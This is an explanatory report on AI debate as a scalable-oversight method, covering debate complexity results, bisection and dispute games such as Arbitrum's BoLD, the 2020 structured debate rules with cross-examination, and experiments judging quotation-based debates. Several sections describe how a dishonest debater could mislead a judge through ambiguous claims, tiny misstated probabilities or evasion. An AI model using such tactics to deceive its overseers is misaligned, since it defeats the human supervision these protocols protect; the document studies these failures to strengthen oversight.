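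4. If Bob stops at a question for the oracle, the judge puts it to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her probability, and Bob wins if it is not.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the program's final answer decides who wins.

Suppose Alice states a probability of 0.75, then picks 0.7 while Bob picks 0.6. The sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the debate continues with a yes. Neither debater can control the result as long as the other picks at random and keeps the number secret until both have chosen.

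The paper illustrates this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search for studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis on the remaining studies. Alice carries out the plan and gives her reasons at each step, including quotations from the studies.

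At one point Alice excludes a study and says there is a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob stops the debate there, and the judge sends only that question to human raters. Alice wins if about three-quarters of them find a clear flaw. If nearly all of them do, she loses even though most raters agree that the study is flawed, because her probability was too low.

The researcher can also let Alice propose the plan. She justifies each part and carries out the plan, and Bob can challenge the justification as well. The theorem for this version includes the work of defending a plan but not of finding one.

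### Small errors that add up

Alice could also cheat by slightly misstating every probability. Suppose a plan gives the answer yes only if 1,000 separate judgements all come out as yes, and each has a 99.87% chance of doing so. The overall chance of a yes is about 27%. If Alice says 99.97% each time, the overall chance appears to be about 74%. She has reversed the likely answer with an error of a tenth of a percentage point at each step, and Bob would struggle to prove such a small error.

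The protocol therefore needs a limit, which the paper calls K, on how sensitive the final answer is to small errors. If each of the oracle's probabilities changes by at most some small amount, the probability of a final yes must change by less than K times that amount. In the example, K has to be more than 450. If the plan instead returned one of the 1,000 judgements at random, the same errors would change the probability of a final yes by only a tenth of a percentage point, and K would be about 1.

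The number of questions people must answer grows with the square of K. With K above 450, the square is more than 200,000, so it would be less work for people to check all 1,000 judgements. In general, the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

The table compares the three main results, leaving out constant factors. T is the number of steps, S is the size of the program's memory and l is the length of a question to the oracle.

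| Protocol | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Questions for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| Full record, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| Probabilities, with cross-examination | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The first two protocols always give the right verdict if the side with the correct answer plays honestly. In the third, that side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.

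A constant number of questions can still be very large. If K is 1, the published protocol requires the raters' answers to be within 1/600 of Alice's probability, and the judge has to collect about 20 million answers to check this. The proof only has to show that the number does not grow with the length of the argument. A practical version would need a check that uses far fewer answers.

The authors also checked the correctness of this protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a page in Lean's package index, the formal version covers the protocol's correctness and counts the questions to the oracle, but does not cover memory use. It also defines K for each input separately instead of for all inputs together, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing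 a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". The computer check rules out mistakes in the proof, but cannot show that a real research plan has a small K or that people's answers are right.

### Checking work done by other people's computers

Complexity theorists studied competing debaters long before AI debate. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz with introducing the model, in which a weak referee questions two opponents with unlimited computing power. In 1997, Feige and Kilian showed that the referee can decide every problem in PSPACE with one round of private questions. With polynomially many rounds, the referee can decide every problem that a computer can solve in exponential time.

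*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) applies the idea to cloud computing. A customer with a weak computer pays several cloud servers to run the same program. If the servers disagree, the customer searches for the first step where their results differ and runs that step. The customer gets the right answer if at least one server is honest, even without knowing which one. At each stage, the servers send a hash, a short code calculated from the data in their memory, instead of the full contents. Finding two different sets of data with the same hash is practically impossible, so a server cannot later change what it claimed. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype for Windows programs, which the researchers tested on commercial cloud servers.

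*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to the training of neural networks. If two companies claim to have done the same training run but return different models, the referee finds the training step where they diverged, then the single mathematical operation within it. Running that operation takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The companies exchange up to 100 hashes at a time, which in practice is faster than halving.

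Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. In Verde, two honest companies with different chips could therefore end up in dispute, and the referee would blame one of them for a rounding difference. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes different chips calculate in the same order, which made training and running a small Llama model about 60% slower. If every company cheats, the referee still accepts one of the wrong results.

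*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the approach from checking a computation to assessing the quality of a model that the referee cannot look inside. It again uses two competing systems, one of them honest.

### A dispute game with money at stake

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, uses bisection to protect its users' money. Running programs on Ethereum is expensive, so Arbitrum does the calculations on its own computers and posts only the results to Ethereum. Participants called validators can challenge a result they think is wrong, and a program on Ethereum settles the dispute.

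In *BoLD*, Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) describe the game that Arbitrum launched in 2020. Daria defends a result and Charlie challenges it. Daria posts a hash of the computer's state at the midpoint of the computation, Charlie picks a half to dispute, and they repeat this until they disagree about one instruction. Daria then has to prove that this instruction gives the result she claimed, and Ethereum checks her proof. In practice, players could split the computation into more than two parts at a time. With 32 parts, a million steps would take four rounds instead of 20.

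Each player has a clock that runs only during their turn, as in chess, and loses if it reaches zero. This means a player cannot avoid defeat by ignoring a question, as dishonest debaters did in OpenAI's 2019 debates. But the clocks cannot be very short, because an attacker may be able to block an honest player's messages for a while. The designers allow about a week for this, plus a few hours for the moves.

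The clocks limited the length of each game but not of the whole dispute. An attacker could enter under many names, then have these players challenge one another and lose as slowly as possible. With N players, the attacker could delay the result by about 2N times the time on one clock, so Arbitrum at first allowed only approved validators to take part.

A newer version called BoLD replaced this game on 12 February 2025 and is open to anyone. Validators now commit to the whole history of the computation at the start, not only to its final state. Each later midpoint has to match that history, so a player who starts with a true claim can no longer lose on purpose by posting a false midpoint. If that player stops, any honest validator can continue the defence. Arbitrum accepts a claim once it has gone uncontested for a total of, currently, 6.4 days.

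According to Arbitrum's technical guide *BoLD*, one dispute can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, with up to 2⁴² instructions in each block. Narrowing the dispute to a single instruction takes at most 68 halvings. The validators first find the disputed block, then a group of about eight million instructions within it, and finally the disputed instruction. Committing to all of a block's instructions at once would require more than four terabytes of hashes.

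Validators must deposit money before they can post a result. Arbitrum's *BoLD FAQ* gives the deposit as 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency. Honest validators get their deposits back and dishonest ones lose theirs. Arbitrum sends most of the lost deposits to a common fund, so the game is not zero-sum. The honest side receives only 1%, because an attacker who secretly played both sides could otherwise win back much of the money.

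*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false result accepted could steal about $10 billion. The defence relies on the program on Ethereum following exactly the same rules as the computers that did the original calculation. If a bug made the program accept a false instruction, an honest validator could choose the correct half every time and still lose.

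## Rules for what may be argued at each stage

Bisection works because every step of a computation follows a known rule, so a wrong result must come from a step that breaks its rule. An argument in ordinary English has no such list of steps. After their free-text debates failed in 2019, Barnes and colleagues tried to get the same effect with rules about what each debater may say at each point. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, added a rule against each one and tried again. They published the resulting rules in 2020.

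### One round of the debate

At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round has five steps:

1. Both debaters write an argument for their own position at the same time. Each argument consists of two to four supporting claims. Together with the claim or objection it supports, it can be up to 250 characters long, or about 40 words.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and writes objections to it, again at the same time. They can raise as many as fit into 250 characters. An objection can dispute one supporting claim or the structure of the whole argument.
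3. Each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the topic of a new round.
5. When the debate reaches a set depth, or no challenged objections remain, the judge decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. Whoever wins this last round wins the whole debate.

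Under the new rules, the debaters write at the same time, and the honest one always presents a case. This is meant to keep the dishonest debater from setting the terms of the debate, as it often did in 2019. Writing at the same time also reduces the advantage of speaking first or last. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had raised a related worry from competitive debating, where building a case and attacking one are not equally easy.

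Objections to an argument's structure are for cases where every claim is true but the conclusion does not follow. The restaurant debate lacked this kind of objection.

Having to concede or challenge each objection stops a debater from ignoring it or pretending not to understand. It also shows the judge which objections are still in dispute. An honest debater can concede a petty objection without much harm to their case, but if a dishonest debater concedes a fatal one, their argument then includes its own refutation. If they challenge it instead, the whole debate may depend on it.

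Continuing with a single objection keeps the debaters from repeating their most persuasive points. The rules do not specify who picks the objection. To be cautious, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater pick, so the honest one had to be able to win on any objection still in dispute. In real use, nobody would know which debater was dishonest, so a protocol would need another way to pick.

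The judge has to assume that at least one debater is completely honest. The judge can then decide the debate on a single proven lie and accept anything both sides agree on, which is much easier than weighing two long arguments. The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still a debater's best strategy if it beats every dishonest strategy in front of such a judge.

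A judge who rewards only complete honesty could cause trouble in training, because two debaters who both start out dishonest would have no reason to become slightly more honest. One reader of the writeup suggested that the judge would usually catch the more frequent liar first, which would push both debaters toward honesty.

A program can enforce most of these rules. It can count characters, hide each argument until both are finished, and keep a list of open objections. It can also ensure that a reference such as "(3)" always stands for the exact words of an earlier claim. The arguments and objections in a round total at most 1,000 characters, which suits the team's aim of a verdict within ten minutes.

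### Eight primes or nine?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules by asking how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. Suppose Alice is dishonest and says nine.

| Round | Alice's claim | Bob's objection | Alice's supporting claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 9 primes up to 20 | There are 8 | 5 up to 10, and 4 from 11 to 20 |
| 2 | There are 5 primes up to 10 | There are 4 | 3 up to 5, and 2 between 5 and 10 |
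| 3 | There are 2 primes between 5 and 10 | There is only 1 | None needed |

This resembles the halving method for counting primes, but Alice can exploit the ambiguity of the word "between". If 5 counts as being between 5 and 10, both of her claims in round 2 are true, because there are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). But she has counted 5 twice, so the claims do not show that there are five primes. If 5 does not count, she has not counted it twice, but her second claim is false because the only prime between 5 and 10 is 7. Alice would like to use the first meaning when Bob disputes her count and the second when he disputes her addition.

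Before choosing his objection, Bob asks a copy of Alice to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. Bob therefore objects to the count and quotes this answer. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds one prime and decides for Bob. If the copy had included 5, Bob would have objected to the structure of the argument instead.

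### A claim with two meanings

Alice can argue for Y using a claim X that has two meanings, one that is true but does not imply Y and one that implies Y but is false. She argues that X is true and that X implies Y. Whichever step Bob disputes, she says she intended the meaning that makes that step correct. This is close to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which a person makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

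The problem came up in the team's physics debates. In one puzzle, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. Alice argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over. The ice does displace more water than before, but the increase only makes up for the space the air had taken up below the waterline, so the total displacement stays the same and nothing spills. If Bob says the displacement has not increased, Alice says she meant the ice alone. If he says the water won't spill, she says she meant the whole iceberg, including the air.

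Bob could try to explain to the judge that Alice has switched meanings, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple idea. They expected more trouble with less familiar concepts.

A rule against ambiguous claims would not help, because honest debaters also make them. The 250-character limit saves the judge time but makes ambiguity worse, because nobody can define every term in that space. Recursion also makes it worse, since each new round takes a small claim out of its context. Bob can ask Alice in the open debate what she means, which may be enough if there are only two possible meanings. But if a concept takes more words to pin down than the judge can read, Alice will always have some room for ambiguity.

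### Questioning an earlier copy

Cross-examination stops Alice from waiting to see what Bob attacks before she decides what she meant. Instead of making an argument, Bob can ask a question about something she wrote earlier. The question goes to a copy of Alice from just after she wrote that passage, which has no access to the later debate. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. Bob can repeat the question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge, who does not have to read the others.

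Developers can easily question a language model without letting it use the earlier messages in the debate, which is impossible with a human debater. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that developers can run several copies of the model, or delete the earlier messages from its context before asking the question.

In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copies usually say that it means only the ice, Bob objects that an increase in this displacement does not make the water spill over. If they usually say that it includes the air, he objects that the air escapes instead of sinking lower, so the total displacement does not increase.

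If Alice later gives a different answer from a copy of her, Bob can quote the copy to show the contradiction. If more than half of the copies would give a particular answer, the chance that ten in a row all fail to give it is less than one in a thousand. Alice therefore has to either settle the details of her argument in advance, which lets Bob find the flaw, or risk contradicting herself.

Alice could also avoid saying anything definite. If Bob asks a copy of her whether a certain claim is true, it might reply that the question is badly framed. But Bob can quote this reply if Alice later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, though they thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still work. They write that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but give no figures. Cross-examination also carries a risk for honest debaters, because each extra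 answer gives a dishonest opponent another chance to find bad wording.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder problems. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. Without cross-examination, it can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could find the winner by trying every possible debate. This might take an enormous amount of time, but the computer would need only enough memory for one transcript at a time.

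The same limit applies to bisection, where it is a mathematical form of the iceberg problem. If the computer's state is too long for the judge to read, Alice can only summarise it. Many states that fit her summary may agree with the start of the disputed stretch, and many others with the end, even though no single state agrees with both. Alice can then defend either half, so Bob cannot tell which one to pick.

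With cross-examination, Bob can ask copies of Alice from the start of the debate for any single digit of any state. If the copies give the same answer more than half the time for each digit, their majority answers form a complete record of the computation, although nobody could write it out. Bob uses the halving method on this record until only one step is left, and the judge can read the few digits it involves. If Alice's digits match the record, the step breaks the rule. If she changes one, Bob asks fresh copies for that digit until one contradicts her.

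Alice can also defend a solution that is too long to write out. For example, a short rule might describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ regions, and Alice might claim that three colours are enough to colour it without giving any two neighbours the same colour. Bob can ask one copy of Alice for the colour of a region and another copy for the colour of its neighbour. If three colours are not enough, every colouring contains a pair of neighbours that match, and Bob asks about such a pair. If the copies make up their answers instead of following a fixed colouring, he asks several of them about the same region until two disagree.

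This problem belongs to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. NEXP contains PSPACE, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger.

The argument requires Bob to know how Alice's copies would answer, since he must find the matching neighbours among an astronomical number of pairs. Barnes and colleagues assume he knows this because both debaters are copies of the same model. One reader objected that two copies working on different puzzles would not know each other's solutions. A reply suggested having the debaters share their internal calculations as well, as if one model were answering for both sides.

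The debaters must also play perfectly. According to *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), such a result means that if they do, and the judge follows the right strategy, the judge can trust the answer to any problem in the complexity class but may still be unable to verify it.

In the discussion of that post, one reader argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, so real debaters will never play perfectly, and proofs about perfect play cannot establish that they are safe. Another replied that such proofs are still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it would reach the best solution with unlimited data and computing power. The NEXP result shows that the rules themselves don't prevent debate from working, but it offers little reassurance about real debaters, who may face arguments too large for either of them to check.

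More recent work also uses "cross-examination" for a simpler procedure, in which Bob points to one error in Alice's full record. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate how little of the transcript the judge then has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of 1,048,576 logic gates, each of which turns two inputs into one output. The judge can settle the dispute by reading 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate Bob means, one gives its output and two give its inputs. Bob does not need to question any copies because Alice's answers are already fixed in writing, but this only works if the record is short enough to write out.

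### Cross-examining people

Barnes and colleagues tested their rules with human debaters, who can't be copied, so they designed two substitutes for copying. In the version for two people, Bob predicts how Alice will answer each question. If she surprises him, they return to the round he asked about, Alice commits to an answer, and they replay the debate from there. If they reach the end without going back, each has correctly predicted every answer they needed, so the result is the same as if both had committed to their answers from the start.

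A losing player could keep sending the debate back, so this version depends on players acting in good faith. Barnes and colleagues thought this was acceptable because the human game was only a stand-in for debates between AI systems, where copying the systems would replace sending the debate back.

The other version uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside. They can share notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Bob suspects that Alice has adjusted an answer to suit the argument, he can challenge it. Alice's partner then comes in, reads everything up to the point Bob asked about, and answers the same question as Alice. Bob's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's partner. If the guess is right, Bob's team wins. If Alice has been consistent, the two answers should be too similar for Bob's partner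 to do better than chance.

The researchers had not tried this version, and readers soon found a flaw. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with less than a 50% chance of winning should issue a challenge even if a wrong guess would lose the debate. One reader suggested asking a yes-or-no question and letting Bob's team win only if Alice and her partner disagree. But Alice and her partner could agree beforehand to say yes to everything. Bob could also ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably disagree.

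### A game without an equilibrium

In cross-examination, a debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of itself, but it also has to give the same answers as its own earlier copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they cannot agree on a move in secret.

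If one team always plays rock, the other can always play paper and win. Choosing at random would make a team harder to predict, but two team-mates who each pick one of the three moves at random will fail to match two times out of three. A team therefore does best by always playing the same move. Its opponents then do best by switching to the move that beats it, so each team keeps having a reason to change its strategy.

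Barnes and colleagues thought that debate with cross-examination had no equilibrium either, and worried that this could make training unstable. The lack of an equilibrium would also make Kovařík and Carey's definition of a truth-promoting debate useless here. Their definition requires every equilibrium to lead to the right answer, and a game with no equilibrium meets this condition automatically.

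When every step has a single correct result, Bob does not need to predict Alice's answers if she has to write out her full record before he points to an error.

### Evidence that a jury does not hear

The 2020 rules restrict the length of an argument, its form and the claim it has to address, but they do not ban any kind of evidence. The US Federal Rules of Evidence do exclude some evidence. They generally admit relevant evidence, meaning evidence that makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. But Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if its value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, wasting time or needless repetition.

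Other, more specific rules limit, for example, the use of a person's character to prove that they acted in keeping with it, and the use of statements made outside court.

Several of these dangers, such as repetition and stalling, also appeared in the 2019 debates. Developers could train AI debaters to avoid such arguments, or have a mediator remove them before the judge sees the transcript.

Excluding relevant evidence helps to find the truth only if the judge would otherwise misuse it. For example, an earlier conviction may be weak evidence that someone is guilty of a new crime, but a jury might treat it as proof. Judges in AI debates also make mistakes, so some exclusions could help. But an exclusion can also remove evidence that the honest side needs, as the ban on background pixels did in the pixel game.

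Deciding what to exclude is also harder in an AI debate than in a jury trial. At trial, the judge rules on the evidence and the jury decides the facts, so the judge can exclude a misleading photograph before the jury sees it. The judge in an AI debate does both jobs and would have to read a misleading argument, recognise it as misleading and then ignore it.

A mediator could do the screening instead, but to apply Rule 403, the mediator would have to compare how persuasive an argument is with how persuasive it should be. Someone who can do this for a difficult scientific question already understands much of what the judge is trying to find out. If the mediator is a powerful AI system, people have to supervise its decisions too, and debate was supposed to make such supervision possible.

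*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) recommends a rule from policy debate, an American competition for school and college students. Each speaker gives a long speech to present arguments and later a shorter rebuttal, which may not introduce new ones. This rule could keep an AI critic from saving its best objection for the last turn, when nobody can reply.

In the discussion of the post, a researcher who works on AI debate suggested a similar rule for free-text debates. Debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new, and developers would train the judge to enforce this. The judge would have to recognise new arguments, which is about as difficult as recognising old ones in different words. The rule could also prevent an honest debater from pointing out a fatal flaw they noticed late.

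The same researcher doubted that human debate formats have much more to offer. If both sides must present their full case at the start, debate can only handle arguments short enough to write out. David Africa, a former debating champion who has experimented with AI debate, thinks these formats teach more about how debate fails. Debaters adapt to whatever the rules and judges reward. In policy debate, many speak at about 300 words a minute to fit in more arguments, and Africa has seen other debaters misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges like them.

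The 2020 rules rely on the opponent, instead of a mediator, to challenge irrelevant arguments. If Alice brings up something irrelevant, Bob can object that it does not support her conclusion. If she disputes his objection, it can become the topic of the next round. Nobody has to screen the arguments beforehand, but the debate may end with a claim about relevance, which is harder to check than a claim about how many primes lie between 5 and 10.

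## Verified quotations as the checkable claim

The 2020 rules narrowed a debate to one small claim, but the judge still had to interpret that claim. Many later experiments used a simpler protocol, in which two debaters can read a long text and the judge cannot. The debaters argue in ordinary English, and a program checks only whether the passages they quote appear in the text.

### How the check works

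The questions usually come from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The experimenters keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and assign one to each debater. Because the stories are fictional and mostly decades old, a human judge can rarely answer from general knowledge.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version of the tool. A debater puts tags around each quotation. The tool searches the story for the same words, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marks the quotation as verified if it finds them and unverified if it doesn't. The instructions tell the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge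 couldn't tell.

The checkable claim here is that the quoted words appear in the story. In bisection, checking the final claim settles the dispute because each round ties the new claim to the one above it. Quotations aren't tied to an answer in this way, so both debaters can accept that every quotation is genuine and still disagree. The judge therefore has to read the whole debate and decide what the quotations show.

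*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about why a family in a story is travelling. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes Reba, a woman who looks forward to a good-sized community with plenty of babies. The other says they want to make money, and quotes the grandfather, who complains that his relatives are waiting to inherit his hundred million dollars. Both quotations are genuine, but Reba's does not mention religion, and the grandfather's is about money he already has.

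### Two experiments without a gain

The first tests on these questions found no benefit from debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 writers to argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and to select one to three passages from the story as evidence. Writers earned a bonus whenever they convinced a judge, and it was five times larger for a wrong answer, which is harder to defend. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at everything, including the story.

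| What the judges could see | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Story only | 62.5–70.2% |
| Story and selected passages | 72.3–74.0% |
| Story, selected passages and arguments | 67.7–71.7% |

The ranges cover three ways of choosing the wrong answer. In all three, the selected passages helped, and adding the arguments did not help further. In a later survey of 91 workers, 21 said they ignored the arguments because they distrusted them.

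Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because neither writer answered the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a counter-argument to each side. The researchers picked the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. With only the story and selected passages, the judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and abstained on the rest. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers gave them a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the error rate was about 13% with or without arguments. Seeing the arguments never made a statistically significant difference.

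One question asks about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The ship begs a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. Both writers quoted these lines. One used them to show that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed. The other argued that the masters must be bounty hunters, since bounty hunters want their captives undamaged.

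The honest writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. This is a good objection, but no quotation can prove it, because a quotation can only show what is in the story. Similarly, the debaters in the pixel game could not reveal a blank part of the image. The judge can still learn something if the other side doesn't quote a line about bounty hunters, because a debater who could have quoted one would have done so.

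### Human debaters and a judge who pays for time

In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. They recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, removed the judges' access to the story, and let the judges ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

The judge began by saying how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and the debaters took turns. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotation. After each round, the judge could stop or pay a small penalty to continue. The judge's score was

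log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% straight away scores −1, and one who is certain and right scores 0. Raising p from 80% to 90% improves the score by 0.17, which is worth three more rounds but not four. The penalty matters because, without it, the debaters could go on quoting until the judge had read the whole story.

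Debates were more accurate than consultancies (84% against 74%) and shorter (2.7 rounds on average against 4.0), and they revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). The average score was −0.89 for debate and −1.24 for consultancy. By this measure, a judge would have done better to say 50% at the start than to listen to a human consultant. This is possible at 74% accuracy because confident mistakes lose many points. A judge who gives the correct answer a probability of only 5% loses more than four points.

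Michael and colleagues also studied what went wrong in the debates that judges decided incorrectly. In 25% of them, the judge stopped after a single round, so nobody answered the opening statements. In another 8%, the judge changed their mind and stopped before the other side could reply. In 46%, the honest debater missed important evidence. These percentages are rough because they describe only about 25 debates.

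When GPT-4 argued, judges' accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also worse than human consultants at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 60% of the time when a human consultant did.

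The contrast with the 2022 results may come from the longer debates, the judge's questions or the hidden story, which cannot be separated in this experiment. The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments with selected passages from both sides, whereas Michael and colleagues compared two experts with one and did not test how well judges would have done with the quotations alone.

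Around the same time, Ansh Radhakrishnan reported a simpler version in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The developers trained the debaters to win and the judge to pick the correct answer. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement probably came from training the judge.

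### Persuasive AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters by making them more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the most convincing one. Debates had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write twice as much, so that judges read about the same amount in both formats.

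| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | At least 89% (estimate) |

The 60% for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so that comparison is approximate. People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, which suggests that the judge's questions were not why the 2023 debates worked.

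The researchers then compared debaters of different strength and found that the AI judge became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, because persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more. Accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but developers had trained all of these models to be honest, which may have made them poor liars.

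The low score for consultancy also exaggerates the value of an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues found that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the consultants defended the wrong answer, so a judge that always agreed would be right only half the time.

Khan and colleagues also ran the comparison missing in 2023. In one version the debaters could only quote, in another they could only argue, and in the standard version they did both. The AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. The researchers kept the arguments anyway because people find a bare list of quotations unnatural to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

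### When the judge has the same information

A judge who can't see the story has an unusual kind of ignorance, because a few well-chosen sentences can supply what is missing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate also helps a judge who has all the information but is less capable. They used nine sets of questions, on subjects including general knowledge, mathematics, logic and images. The debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones.

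When the debaters had a text to quote from, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but every judge did better reading the text itself than judging a debate. On the text-only questions where both sides had the same information, GPT-3.5 did better with a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. Khan and colleagues had found much the same with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. Debate beat simpler methods on only one of ten sets of questions.

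This likely has several causes. A judge who cannot see the story starts with little more than a guess, so almost any evidence helps. A judge with the same information as the debaters may already know the answer, and then a persuasive wrong argument can only do harm. Such a judge can also ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge.

The main limit of quotation checking is that it can't settle a disagreement about a step in a logical argument. The judge has to work out for itself whether the step follows. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Of 12 failed debates about common misconceptions, six had ambiguous questions, and the dishonest debater had chosen the reading that suited its answer.

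Debate still did better than consultancy on all the tasks. For a more realistic comparison, Kenton and colleagues also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. With a text to read, it chose correctly 88% of the time, and judges who heard only this model were more accurate overall than judges who also heard an opponent. But when the model chose wrongly, judges who also heard an opponent noticed the mistake far more often. These cases matter most in training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards it.

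Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called the results without a hidden text "a little bit disappointing". He also pointed out that the experiments had made supervisors more accurate, whereas the aim is to train more accurate models. The 2026 training experiment on mathematics problems, where the debaters had no text to quote, did show a small gain in model accuracy.

### What the opponent adds

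Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate itself. They rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge was in that side at the end. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo they had trained on earlier human judgements, because the ordinary version agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Training the debater made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate on 433 test questions, even though they did not give the debater the correct answers. Training a consultant had no such effect.

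They also compared four ways of presenting the arguments to the judge, which separates the possible benefits of an opponent.

| Format | What it adds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The other side's case, which the judge scores separately | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% |
| Debate | Debaters who see and can answer each other's arguments | 77% |

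Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, but 7 of these came from hearing a case for both answers. The other 2 may not come from rebuttals, because the debaters and consultants had also trained differently. During training, the debater learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more. A judge is more likely to accept a consultant's unsupported claim when there is nothing to compare it with.

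In these experiments, therefore, an opponent helped mainly by selecting a second set of evidence. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the most common reason for a wrong verdict was that the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to quote the decisive passage. This played a part in 74% of the mistakes. An opponent who has read the story can quote that passage without being asked.

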